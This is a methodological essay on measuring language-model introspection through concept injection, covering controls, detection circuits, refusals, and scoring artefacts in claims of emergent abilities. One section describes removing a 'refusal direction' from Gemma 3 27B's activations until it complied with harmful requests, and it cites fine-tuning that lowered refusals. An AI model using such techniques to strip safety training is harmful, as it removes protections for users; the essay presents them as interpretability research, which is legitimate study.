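Some of these reports may come from a readiness to accept strange claims. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen3-235B said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also said "yes" 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the introspection question at the same settings, so some detection remains after subtracting them. But it is much less than the raw rate suggests, even for a model with no false alarms on trials without an injection.

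### Reports that bypass the state

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a problem with many experiments of this kind. An intervention can create a state and also, by a separate route, make the model describe that state correctly. For example, training a model to take risks might directly teach it to call itself a risk-taker. The description would be accurate and would change along with the behaviour, but it wouldn't depend on the behaviour.

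Naming an injected concept clearly has this weakness, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely. Detecting an injection may have it too, even though bread has nothing to do with injections. A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post suggested that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to have detected a thought would let it do so. Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post acknowledging this possibility.

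Lindsey tested this idea by changing the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 no longer had to claim a detection in order to talk about a concept, but it still claimed one on 18% of 50 injected trials, about as often as before. Macar and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, including when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept. The apple answers also count against the idea, because a model that says "yes" to get a chance to talk about bread should go on to talk about bread.

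### A circuit for detection

To find out how Gemma 3 27B detects injections, Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used a tool that breaks a layer's work into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. In layers 45 to 61, they found features they call gates, which push the model towards answering "no" and are typically most active when there is no injection. Just after the injected layer, they found hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the gates. Many respond only to certain kinds of disturbance. For example, one that normally responds to geological terms becomes more active when "granite" is injected. Enough evidence of any kind suppresses the gates, so the model no longer answers "no" by default.

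The researchers checked this by altering the gates directly. Resetting the main gates to their untouched values on injected trials cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into untouched ones made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Doing the same with the features that most strongly promote "yes" had almost no effect, which suggests that injection doesn't work by pushing the model towards "yes".

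A test with opposite vectors also indicates that detection doesn't come from a single "yes" direction that some concept vectors happen to contain. If it did, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted one vector from the other, in both orders, to get opposite vectors. The model detected both vectors in 23.3% of pairs.

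These results rule out the simplest form of yes-bias, but they are weaker evidence against a general drift towards uncertainty. Many of the gates respond to the wording of negative answers to ordinary questions. If a disturbance suppresses these features regardless of the question, the model will become less confident in every "no". Repeating the analysis while the model answers "Is the Earth flat?" would show whether the effect is specific to questions about injection.

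Finding a circuit also doesn't settle whether the model represents its state as a state. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain length. The rule would be reliable and respond to an internal cause, but few people would call it introspection. A detector would be more convincing if it responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and the model used its signal for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. It should also respond to injections that don't lengthen the activations, and ignore long activations that have another cause.

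### A checklist of controls

A tester comparing models of different sizes should run the controls on every model, because the biases also vary from model to model. In the 14-model study, the advantage of the introspection question over the factual ones differed by as much as 7 logits between models. A bias that grows or shrinks with size can be mistaken for a change in ability.

| Control | Rival explanation it addresses |
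|---|---|
| Run as many untouched trials as injected ones | The model reports injections whatever happens |
| Repeat the best layer and strength on fresh trials | The best setting was lucky |
| Ask factual questions under the same injection, some with the answer "yes" and some that start from a similar lean | Injection favours "yes" or weakens every preference |
| Ask whether another model has received an injection, or whether the model feels that it has hands | The model goes along with any strange claim in this setting |
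| Inject random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
| Switch the vector off before asking | The active vector produces the answer |
| Ask which sentence the experimenter altered, or which injection was stronger, and rotate the positions | The model favours "yes" or a particular number |
| Ask other questions about the same sentences, such as which is the most abstract | The injection changed what a sentence seems to mean |
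| Create an obsession through the prompt alone, and offer "manipulated prompt" as an answer | The model detects anything odd, including odd text |
| Ask about a concept that doesn't match the injected one, and check wrong guesses for favourites such as "apple" | The model detects a disturbance but guesses its content |
| Let the model talk about any concept even if it detects nothing | The model says "yes" so that it can mention the concept |
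| Return the suspected detector features to their untouched values | The features accompany detection without causing it |

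## Telling the effect of size from the effects of training and prompting

Comparing models of different sizes is difficult even with every control in place, because developers seldom change only the size. The larger models in a family may have had different post-training from the smaller ones, and a prompt that improves one model's performance can worsen another's.

Two studies of the same six models show how much this matters. Both injected concepts into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 assistants, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one, a sweep of 24,600 trials, net detection rose with size up to 14 billion parameters and then collapsed. The other, *Same size, different mind*, an online write-up of 216 trials per model, reports that no model named the injected concept.

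The table lists these alongside the other injection results. Lindsey tested Claude, and Hahami and colleagues tested the small Llama models and Gemma 4. The Gemma 3 figure comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The Qwen3 figures and the higher of the two Llama 405B results come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

| Models | What counted as success | Control | Result |
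|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (sizes undisclosed) | Reports a thought, then names it; best setting | No false alarms in 100 untouched trials | About 20% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | Detects and names the concept; average over settings | Failures on untouched trials, subtracted | −34.8, −12.8, +28.4, +31.3, +41.1, −48.8 points |
| The same six models | Names the concept in a coherent reply; one setting | No successes on untouched trials or with random vectors | 0% at every size |
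| Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | Picks the altered sentence out of five; best setting | Guessing gives 20% | At most 20%, about 65%, about 88% |
| Gemma 4 2B, 4B, 26B | Picks the stronger of two injections; best setting | Guessing gives 50% | About 85%, 90%, 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought | False alarms, subtracted | +38.2 points |
| Qwen3 235B | Reports a thought, among coherent replies | No false alarms in 30 untouched trials | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on layer |
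| Llama 3.1 405B | Reports a thought, among coherent replies | No false alarms in 50 untouched trials | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Reports a thought, then names it coherently | No false alarms in 80 untouched trials | 0 of 400 |

These scores can't be combined into one curve because the tasks differ too much. Llama 8B finds an altered sentence 88% of the time, but that doesn't show it is more introspective than Claude Opus 4.1, which had to say unprompted what the thought was about.

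Comparisons within a row are safer but still need care. Hahami and colleagues report an onset that combines two model families. In Llama it lies somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest Gemma 4 model already passed, so the onset in that family could be anywhere below 2 billion. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model with about 4 billion active parameters, so by that measure it is no larger than the 4-billion one. In the 14-model study, *Introspection or entropy?*, the advantage of the introspection question over factual ones was not ordered by model size.

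### The collapse at 32 billion parameters

The largest Qwen2.5 model refused to take part on 43.9% of trials, typically saying that as an AI it doesn't have thoughts or feelings. The 14-billion-parameter model refused on 0.2%. The sweep scored every refusal as a failure. That is reasonable on an injected trial, where the model has missed something, but on untouched trials the sweep counted failures as false alarms, even though a model that refuses hasn't claimed to detect anything. The largest model's false alarm rate of 64.6% therefore consisted almost entirely of refusals. When it took part, it gave a false alarm 0.8% of the time.

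The net detection rate therefore depends on how the tester scores refusals. If refusals count as failures, the net rate is −48.8 points. If the tester leaves them out, the model detects 20.8% of injections and the net rate is +20.0. If they count as the answer "no", the net rate is about +15.6. With either of the last two methods, the collapse becomes a moderate decline from the 14-billion-parameter model's +41.1.

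Leaving refusals out probably makes the model look better at detecting injections than it is, because injections changed how often it refused. It refused on about 65% of trials without an injection. On injected trials, the refusal rate fell from 58.4% at the weakest strength to zero at the strongest. The injected trials that remain are mostly strong injections, which are probably easier to detect.

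Counting refusals as failures can also change the model size at which a positive net rate first appears. With refusals counted as failures, the 1.5-billion-parameter model has a net rate of −12.8 points, and the 3-billion-parameter model is the smallest with a positive rate. If refusals are excluded, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scores +13.2.

A coding version of the 32-billion-parameter model never refused and scored +58.5 points, the highest of any model in the sweep. Another version, which other researchers had trained to write insecure code, scored +55.0. These results show that size doesn't explain the ordinary assistant's poor score. But refusals can't explain the whole difference, since the coding model detected 59.7% of injections, nearly three times the ordinary model's rate when the ordinary model answered. Alibaba had also pretrained the coding model on trillions of extra tokens,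 mostly code, so the two models differ in much more than how often they refuse.

*Same size, different mind* compared the same pair. The coding model correctly named the concept on 5 of 216 trials, and the ordinary one on none. The write-up presents this as a sign that post-training matters more than size, but notes that it could be luck. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, all five successes would come from the same model about one time in 16, so the evidence is weak.

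The flat line at zero also applies only to naming. Under injection, the six ordinary models claimed to detect a thought on 13.0%, 2.3%, 17.6%, 30.6%, 2.3% and 47.2% of trials, from smallest to largest. The 32-billion-parameter model had the highest rate and the 14-billion one tied for the lowest, nearly the reverse of the sweep, where the 14-billion one did best and the 32-billion one worst. Both tests used the same models, so the differences must come from the prompts, concepts, strengths and scoring.

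### Which stage of training makes the difference

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of one part of their training. OLMo 3.1 is more useful because its developers released the 32-billion-parameter model as it stood after each stage, and Macar and colleagues tested every version. After pretraining, the model often reported injected thoughts, but it also did so on trials without an injection. After supervised fine-tuning, its net detection rate was −11.5 points, meaning that it claimed to detect a thought more often when none had been injected than when one had. After preference training, the rate was +9.8 points, with almost no false alarms.

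Preference training compares a better and a worse answer to the same request. The method used here, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β[*r*(better) − *r*(worse)]).

Here *r* is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since this stage began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. At the start, both values of *r* are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer becomes about seven times as probable (*r* = 2) and the worse answer's probability doesn't change, the loss falls to 0.60 when β is 0.1 and to 0.31 when β is 0.5. A lower β therefore pushes the model further from where it started, because the probabilities must change more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

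To find out which part of this mattered, the team took the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and gave it a short course of extra training on 5,000 pairs of answers. They tried several versions:

| Extra training | Net detection rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Prefer the better answer | +14.4 |
| Prefer either answer at random | +0.6 |
| Prefer the worse answer | −21.8 |
| Imitate the better answers | −13.5 |
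| Imitate the worse answers | −16.2 |

The improvement evidently depends on comparing better answers with worse ones, since training the model to imitate the better answers produced no improvement. The subject of the answers matters much less. Training on mathematics pairs alone produced a gain of 7.8 points, and training on multilingual pairs alone produced a gain of 14.9, though neither kind of pair has any obvious connection with detecting a change in the model's own activations.

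Much of the gain may come from fewer false alarms. The version trained to imitate the better answers both detected and named the concept on 4.6% of injected trials, compared with 7.0% for the version trained to prefer them. This gap is small compared with the 28-point difference in net detection. Perhaps preference training mainly teaches a model not to agree without grounds, so that its answer can depend on a signal it already had.

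The versions had the same size, architecture and earlier training, so the result is good evidence that training causes the difference. It is less clear that preference training is enough in other models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had a net rate of −2.7 points, and similar extra training raised it to +4.6 at best, far below the +38.2 of Google's finished assistant.

The best β also differed between the two models. In OLMo, a β of 0.1 gave +14.4 points and a β of 0.5 gave −0.3. In Gemma, a β of 0.005 gave +4.6 points and a β of 0.1 gave −4.9. A tester who used OLMo's best β for both would have concluded that preference training produces detection in a 32-billion-parameter model but not in a 27-billion-parameter one.

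### Removing refusals from inside the network

An experimenter can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse and see whether detection improves. Macar and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations on harmful and harmless requests and took the average difference as a refusal direction, *r*. While the model ran, they removed from the activations *h* at each layer some of the part that pointed along *r*:

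*h*′ = *h* − *w* × (*h*·*r* ÷ *r*·*r*) × *r*.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and *w* sets how much to remove. If *h* is (3, 4), *r* is (1, 0) and *w* is 1, the result is (0, 4). The team tuned *w* for different groups of layers until the model complied with harmful requests and still wrote coherently. This tuning didn't use the introspection test, so it couldn't have favoured settings that happened to raise the detection score.

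At an injection strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%, and the share of trials on which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Part of this gain depends on the choice of strength. The ordinary model does much better at a strength of 4, but the altered model starts to lose coherence at higher strengths. The net rate (detection minus false alarms) is 38.2 points for the ordinary model at a strength of 4 and 56.5 points for the altered model at a strength of 2. That gain is still large, but much smaller than the nearly sixfold rise in detection at a strength of 2.

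The team ran a simpler version of the experiment on five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's detection improved at some setting, by 14.6 to 58.2 points, while removing a random direction mostly did not help. OLMo 3.1 32B gained least, and its average gain at a strength of 2 was negligible. So refusals can hide very different amounts of ability in models of about the same size.

Refusal training may affect detection mainly by teaching models to deny inner states. In another experiment, the team gave the five finished assistants preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer said that the model has some working counterpart to human feelings, and the other denied it. Detection at a strength of 2 improved in every model, and the low false alarm rate suggests that the models hadn't simply learned to say yes. Pairs that rewarded emotional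 language produced many false alarms, and pairs that rewarded tentative language had no effect.

Training models to detect injections may conflict with safety. The team cites work by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections but made them less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Some of the denial seems to happen very late in a network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the final output step to successive layers of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the coding model from the sweep. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. They suggest post-training as one possible cause of the drop, but they didn't test it against alternatives, such as a default "no" to unfamiliar questions.

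### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

Prompting can change the result as much as training. The coding model's probability of answering "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues explained how a transformer could use its earlier activations and added the summary of Lindsey's paper.

They ran the same comparison on two larger models. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" on injected trials and the probability of "no" on untouched ones, so a model whose answers don't depend on the injection scores 50%.

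| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |

Without the explanation, only Llama clearly beats chance. Adding it makes Llama say "yes" on 97% of untouched trials and do worse than chance, while both Qwen models pass. Even a tester who gives every model the same prompt can easily end up measuring how each model responds to that prompt.

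A prompt can also raise accuracy without explaining the injection accurately. Of 24 prompts, the best for the coding model asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient, and included a few paragraphs of meaningless Latin filler. Accuracy was 84%, against 68% for the vague question without the filler. A higher score on this question doesn't necessarily mean better introspection, because a planted concept might seem salient to a model that doesn't recognise the injection.

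### Why the smallest model gained most from fine-tuning

Hahami and colleagues gave two larger Llama models the same fine-tuning as the 1-billion-parameter one. The smallest ended far ahead on average at finding the altered sentence among ten, where guessing scores 10%:

| Model | Before training | After training | Estimate for layers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 61% |
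| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 51% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44% |

The main reason is probably the choice of layers. During training, the team injected vectors only at layers 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. This covered the whole depth of the smallest model, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, but the 3-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and the 8-billion one has 32. In the test, the team injected vectors at every third layer of each model, so 4 of the 10 layers tested in the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 of the 11 in the 8-billion one were deeper than any used in training.

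The last column estimates how much this matters. It shows what the two larger models must have scored at the other layers if they were only guessing at the deeper ones. On that assumption, the gap between the smallest and largest models shrinks from 32 points to 17.

The training settings may explain some of the rest. In three of the six versions of the training, the 8-billion-parameter model ended at exactly 10.0% on both finding the sentence and choosing the stronger of two injections. Guessing would give 50% on the second task, so training seems to have broken the model in those runs. In the version that worked best, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest at the end of the third and last round, so it may still have been improving. The smallest model peaked after the second round. The team also used vectors of the same length in every model, and these may have been weaker relative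 to the larger models' usual activations.

At their best settings, all three models scored 100% after training, and the two larger ones had already scored 100% before training. The result therefore doesn't show that small models introspect better or are easier to train.

### What a failure rules out

A single success that holds up under the controls shows that a network of that size is large enough to model itself, but a failure rules out only the combinations of training, prompt and test settings that were tried.

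A transformer's success also shows that any transformer at least as deep and as wide is large enough for the task, since it could in principle do the same computation with its spare parameters set to zero. Llama 1B can learn to find the altered sentence, so if Llama 405B failed at that task, the cause would have to be its training or the test.

The null result on Llama 405B concerned the harder task of reporting a thought and then naming it. An independent researcher planted two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, using five strengths and two prompts. None of the 400 replies met the standard. Below a strength of about 11, the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. Above that, it named the concept amid nonsense. Smaller tests at layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. The researcher tentatively concluded that this kind of introspection comes from Anthropic's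 post-training of very large Claude models and isn't general to large assistants.

Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected injections most often when they were made at layer 30 and least often at layer 70. It named the right concept on 12.9% of coherent trials at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. The experiment that produced the null result tested only layers 70 and above, partly because a layer about two-thirds of the way up works best in Claude.

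The two studies barely conflict once we account for the layers. If the true rate of correct naming at layer 84 is 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. Only two of the five strengths, covering 160 trials, were below the point where the text broke down. If only those trials could have succeeded, there would be no successes about a third of the time.

Using only two concepts is also a weakness. In Gemma 3 27B, 63 of 500 concepts went undetected in all 100 trials, so a test with unlucky choices can find no detection in a model that detects many other concepts. The researcher also had to run the model with 8 bits per parameter to save memory, which may have disturbed its activations. The positive result is limited too, because at many layers the model was about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. That result is therefore better evidence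 that the null result depends on the experimental setup than that Llama 405B introspects.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the recipe was more likely to bring the ability out if the model had it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the recipe would bring it out 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 17%. If the recipe would work 10% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 47%.

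*Same size, different mind* shows how a tester can find out which case applies. Its first run also gave 0 of 216 at every size, and its controls looked perfect. But the coding model also scored zero, and because others had reported the effect in that model, this suggested a fault in the method. The author then measured how much an injection changed the probabilities of the next word, and found that it changed them barely more than a random vector did. The injections were about 4 to 18 times weaker than in published work. The author switched to a published strength before looking at any new scores, and the coding model's five successes came after that change.

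A report of failure should include a run of the same code on a model known to pass, and a measurement of how much the injection changed the tested model's output. Without these, a score of zero could simply mean that the injection was too weak for the model to detect.

### When training creates an ability and when it reveals one

This distinction doesn't affect a floor, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what an existing model can do. An ability that training reveals was already in the model, and ordinary tests missed it.

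Macar and colleagues trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers and added it to Gemma 3 27B's activations at one layer on every trial. On 100 concepts that weren't in the training, detection rose by 74.7 points, with no false alarms. The vector seems too small to hold a new detector for so many concepts, so most of the machinery must already have been in the model's 27 billion parameters. The vector also helped when the experimenters injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the same layers remained important. These results suggest that the training revealed an ability the model already had.

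Preference training seems to have created introspection more than revealed it. In Gemma's base model, the main gate feature responds to injections much more weakly than in the finished model, and two other gates don't show the pattern at all. Layer 45, which matters most for detection in the finished model, has no special role in the base model. Post-training may therefore have built most of this detector and also trained the model to make the denials that hide it. If so, whether training created or revealed introspection in Gemma depends on the stage of training.

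Llama 1B is harder to judge. Before training, it found the altered sentence only 15.4% of the time even at its best setting, so there was little sign of an existing ability that training could bring out. The fine-tuning also adjusted about 11 million added parameters, easily enough to build a new mechanism. Hahami and colleagues argue that the training brought out an existing general capacity, because the model also improved at comparing the strengths of two injections, a task it hadn't trained on. Its average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%. The rise from 49.9% to 100% at the best setting is stronger evidence. It shows that the model learned something it could use on another task, but a newly built mechanism could also produce that result.

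A classifier trained on the model's activations before fine-tuning could also help. If it can identify which sentence the experimenter altered, using activations from just before the model answers, fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the answer. Otherwise, fine-tuning probably has to build the pathway that carries the information to that point. The tester should also train the classifier on shuffled labels to check that it isn't just memorising.

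The number of examples a model needs is another clue. If it fails at first but succeeds after a dozen examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs thousands, but only a dozen for a similar task about the text itself, training is more likely to have created the ability.

### Separating size from training in practice

Ready-made assistants are a poor starting point for measuring the effect of size, because each has its own post-training. It is better to begin with the base models of one family and train them all in the same way. A tester also needs to try several kinds of training at one size, to learn how much the choice matters. Combining the two gives a table like this one, with invented net detection rates:

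| Recipe | 1B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own assistant | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| The same assistant with its refusal direction removed | 4 | 19 | 33 |
| Base model with the tester's preference training | 3 | 17 | 30 |
| Base model fine-tuned to detect injections | 58 | 61 | 60 |

The top row's drop between 8 billion and 30 billion parameters disappears when the refusal direction is removed, so it comes from the developer's training and doesn't show that the ability peaks at 8 billion. The ability still rises with size when the tester trains every model the same way, so the likely cause is size or something that grows with it, such as depth. The bottom row shows that 1 billion parameters are enough for the task, so in this example size affects how readily detection appears without special training but has little effect on whether a model can learn it.

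Models should be trained with equal effort rather than identical settings, because OLMo's best β spoiled the result in Gemma. Each model should get the same data, the same number of training runs to find good settings, and the same set of prompts. The tester should inject at the same relative depths in each model, and at strengths that are the same fraction of its usual activations.

An equal search budget matters because making more attempts raises the best score by luck alone. If chance moves each score by about 4 points, the best of 5 attempts will be about 5 points above the true average, and the best of 40 about 9 points above it. A tester who made 40 attempts on the largest model and 5 on the smallest would therefore find the largest about 4 points ahead even if the two were equally good.

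Testers need to report refusals separately from other replies. A reply can name the right concept, report an injected thought without naming the right concept, deny having an injected thought, refuse to answer, or make no sense. If testers publish counts of all five kinds, separately for trials with and without an injection, readers can calculate the net detection rate under any scoring rule they prefer. In the Qwen2.5 sweep, readers could then have seen that the 32-billion-parameter model's false alarms were refusals.

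A tester who can't afford the whole table should still fine-tune the smallest model, because a pass there rules out any higher floor.

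## Deciding whether a curve contains a threshold

After training networks of every size in the same way, a tester still has to decide whether their scores contain a threshold. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022 even when they agreed on every score. Most of those disagreements were about arithmetic and exam questions, but the mistakes they found are just as easy to make in tests of self-modelling.

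### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores wouldn't have predicted it. In the many cases they collected, scores typically stayed near chance up to some model size (the onset) and then rose sharply (the jump). GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters.

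Wei and colleagues didn't think an ability appears at a fixed model size. Their table lists success on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, though for different selections of subjects. They also warned against reading too much into a failure. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the network's design or training objective. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion without a major design change.

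The table's entry on self-knowledge comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who compared two ways of finding out whether a model knows an answer. Asking the model whether its proposed answer was true beat the older method only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. This is an onset, but two smooth curves that cross would produce it without a jump in either.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, used 39 main scoring rules, and over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of them. Both give full marks or nothing, one for an exactly correct answer and the other for assigning the highest probability to the right option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer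 was wrong, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the exact-answer rule but asked many more questions, even the smallest model beat guessing.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In six of their cases, the probability of the right answer was already improving in models whose scores hadn't moved. But they pointed out that this doesn't show at what size the score will start to rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one. The answer seems to depend on what the score is for. A hospital that needs a model to get a whole report right cares about a jump in the strict score, while someone who wants to know whether the network changed suddenly needs the finer one.

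### How scoring creates a jump

Suppose a model succeeds at a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Parameters | Each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 billion | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 4 billion | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
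| 8 billion | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 16 billion | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each doubling adds ten points to the per-step success rate. In the last column, the first doubling adds half a point and the final one adds 24. With only 100 tasks, the two smallest models would most likely both score zero, and the ability would seem to begin at 4 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive a similar effect from scaling laws. If a model with *N* parameters has an average error of (*N*/*c*)^α per token, where *c* is a constant and α is negative, then its chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is roughly

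exp(−*L* × (*N*/*c*)^α).

When model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, a larger *L* shifts this curve towards bigger models without changing its shape. If α were −0.5, increasing *L* from one token to ten would shift the curve to models 100 times as large. The onset can therefore depend heavily on the answer length the tester requires.

Introspection tests often require several things at once. An injection trial may count as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports a thought and names the right concept. Suppose that, across four models of increasing size, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of replies are coherent, the same percentages of coherent replies report a thought, and the same percentages of those reports name the right concept. The combined scores are 3%, 13%, 34% and 73%. Each part rises by 20 points per step, but the combined score rises by 10, then 22, then 39. Publishing the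 three parts separately avoids this distortion and shows which part most limits the small models' scores.

Even a single "yes" or "no" answer can create a jump in the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a test can turn a smooth underlying score into a pass once the score exceeds some cut-off. In an injection experiment, the underlying score is the model's lean towards "yes", measured here in log-odds. If four models have leans of −3, −1, +1 and +3 on injected trials, their probabilities of answering "yes" are 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. If the software always picks the likelier word, they answer "yes" on 0%, 0%, 100% and 100% of trials. A tester who records the leans themselves will see a straight line instead of a jump.

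### A threshold in loss

Some sudden changes in scores remain under a different scoring method. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

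For the exam questions, the same thing happened when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option, which has no cut-off. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, had already been improving before that point. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better, but it can fall even if the model gets no better at identifying the right option. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues used a Brier score to show that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear, so part of that smooth improvement may only have been a loss of misplaced confidence.

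Du and colleagues found a bend, where a flat line starts to slope upwards, rather than a jump. The bend occurs at a particular loss, not a particular model size, so if a self-modelling ability behaves the same way, it won't begin at any single parameter count. Testers also can't assume that the bend will be at a loss of 2.2 in models with different training text or a different tokenizer.

### When luck in training decides

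Two models of the same size can turn out differently because their training started from different random numbers, known as seeds. Most graphs of ability against size don't show this variation because they plot only one model per size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest size, every model failed. From three layers upwards, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the share that succeeded grew with model size. The most common result therefore jumped at some size, while the average rose much more smoothly. The two groups also appeared under a score based on loss, so the original scoring method hadn't created them.

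An invented example shows how this affects a study with one model per size. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and that the chance of success is 20% at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 2 billion, 60% at 4 billion and 80% at 8 billion. The true average scores are then 26%, 42%, 58% and 74%, a steady rise of 16 points per doubling. But a tester who trains one model at each size will see scores jump once from 10% to 90% and never drop about 54% of the time, and the jump could come after any of the first three sizes. Another 39% of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

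In another of their tasks, which involved counting, the average score fell and then rose again as the models got wider. The successful models improved steadily with width, and only the share of models that succeeded fell and then rose. An average score can therefore decline with size because fewer models succeed, even if the best models at each size keep getting better.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the Pythia models, which include ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of digits from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million. In a typical model, the probability of the right digit stayed very low for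 a long time and then rose sharply between two saved versions. When the team copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier one, the earlier one could do most of the task. The change inside each network was therefore real and sudden, but its timing varied by seed, and it came sooner on average in larger models. With less training, the smallest size at which every seed succeeded might well have been larger.

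Introspection tests mostly use existing models, each from a single training run. When a 3-billion-parameter model passes and a 1-billion-parameter model fails, nobody knows whether a second model of either size would have done the same.

### One set of models with a jump and a gentle slope

Hahami and colleagues' untrained Llama models had to find the altered sentence among ten, where guessing scores 10%. Their best and average scores look very different:

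| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of layer and strength | 24 | 40 | 44 |
| Score at the best combination | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all combinations | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

The best scores jump between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then can't rise any further. The averages follow a gentle slope. A straight line from the first average to the last, with model size on a logarithmic scale, passes through 13.4% at 3 billion parameters, one percentage point below the measured average.

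Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. If 2 of the 3-billion-parameter model's 40 combinations scored 100% and the rest were guesses, the average would be 14.5%, almost exactly the real figure. For the largest model, three or four perfect combinations out of 44 would be enough to produce its average. The best score depends on whether the model can find the sentence under any conditions, while the average depends on how many conditions allow it. The average also depends on the tester's grid, because adding late layers at which every model fails would lower it. The best score is the right one for finding a floor. A tester making a claim about how an ability grows should publish the score for every combination.

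Even the smallest model's best score, 15.4%, is hard to interpret. Each combination had 500 trials. If these were all independent, a guessing model's best score across the 24 combinations would be about 12.6%, so 15.4% would suggest a weak ability below the claimed onset. But the trials tested 50 concepts ten times each, and some concepts are much easier to detect than others. If repeated trials with one concept add little new information, the 500 trials may be equivalent to only about 100 independent ones, and luck alone would give a best score of nearly 16%.

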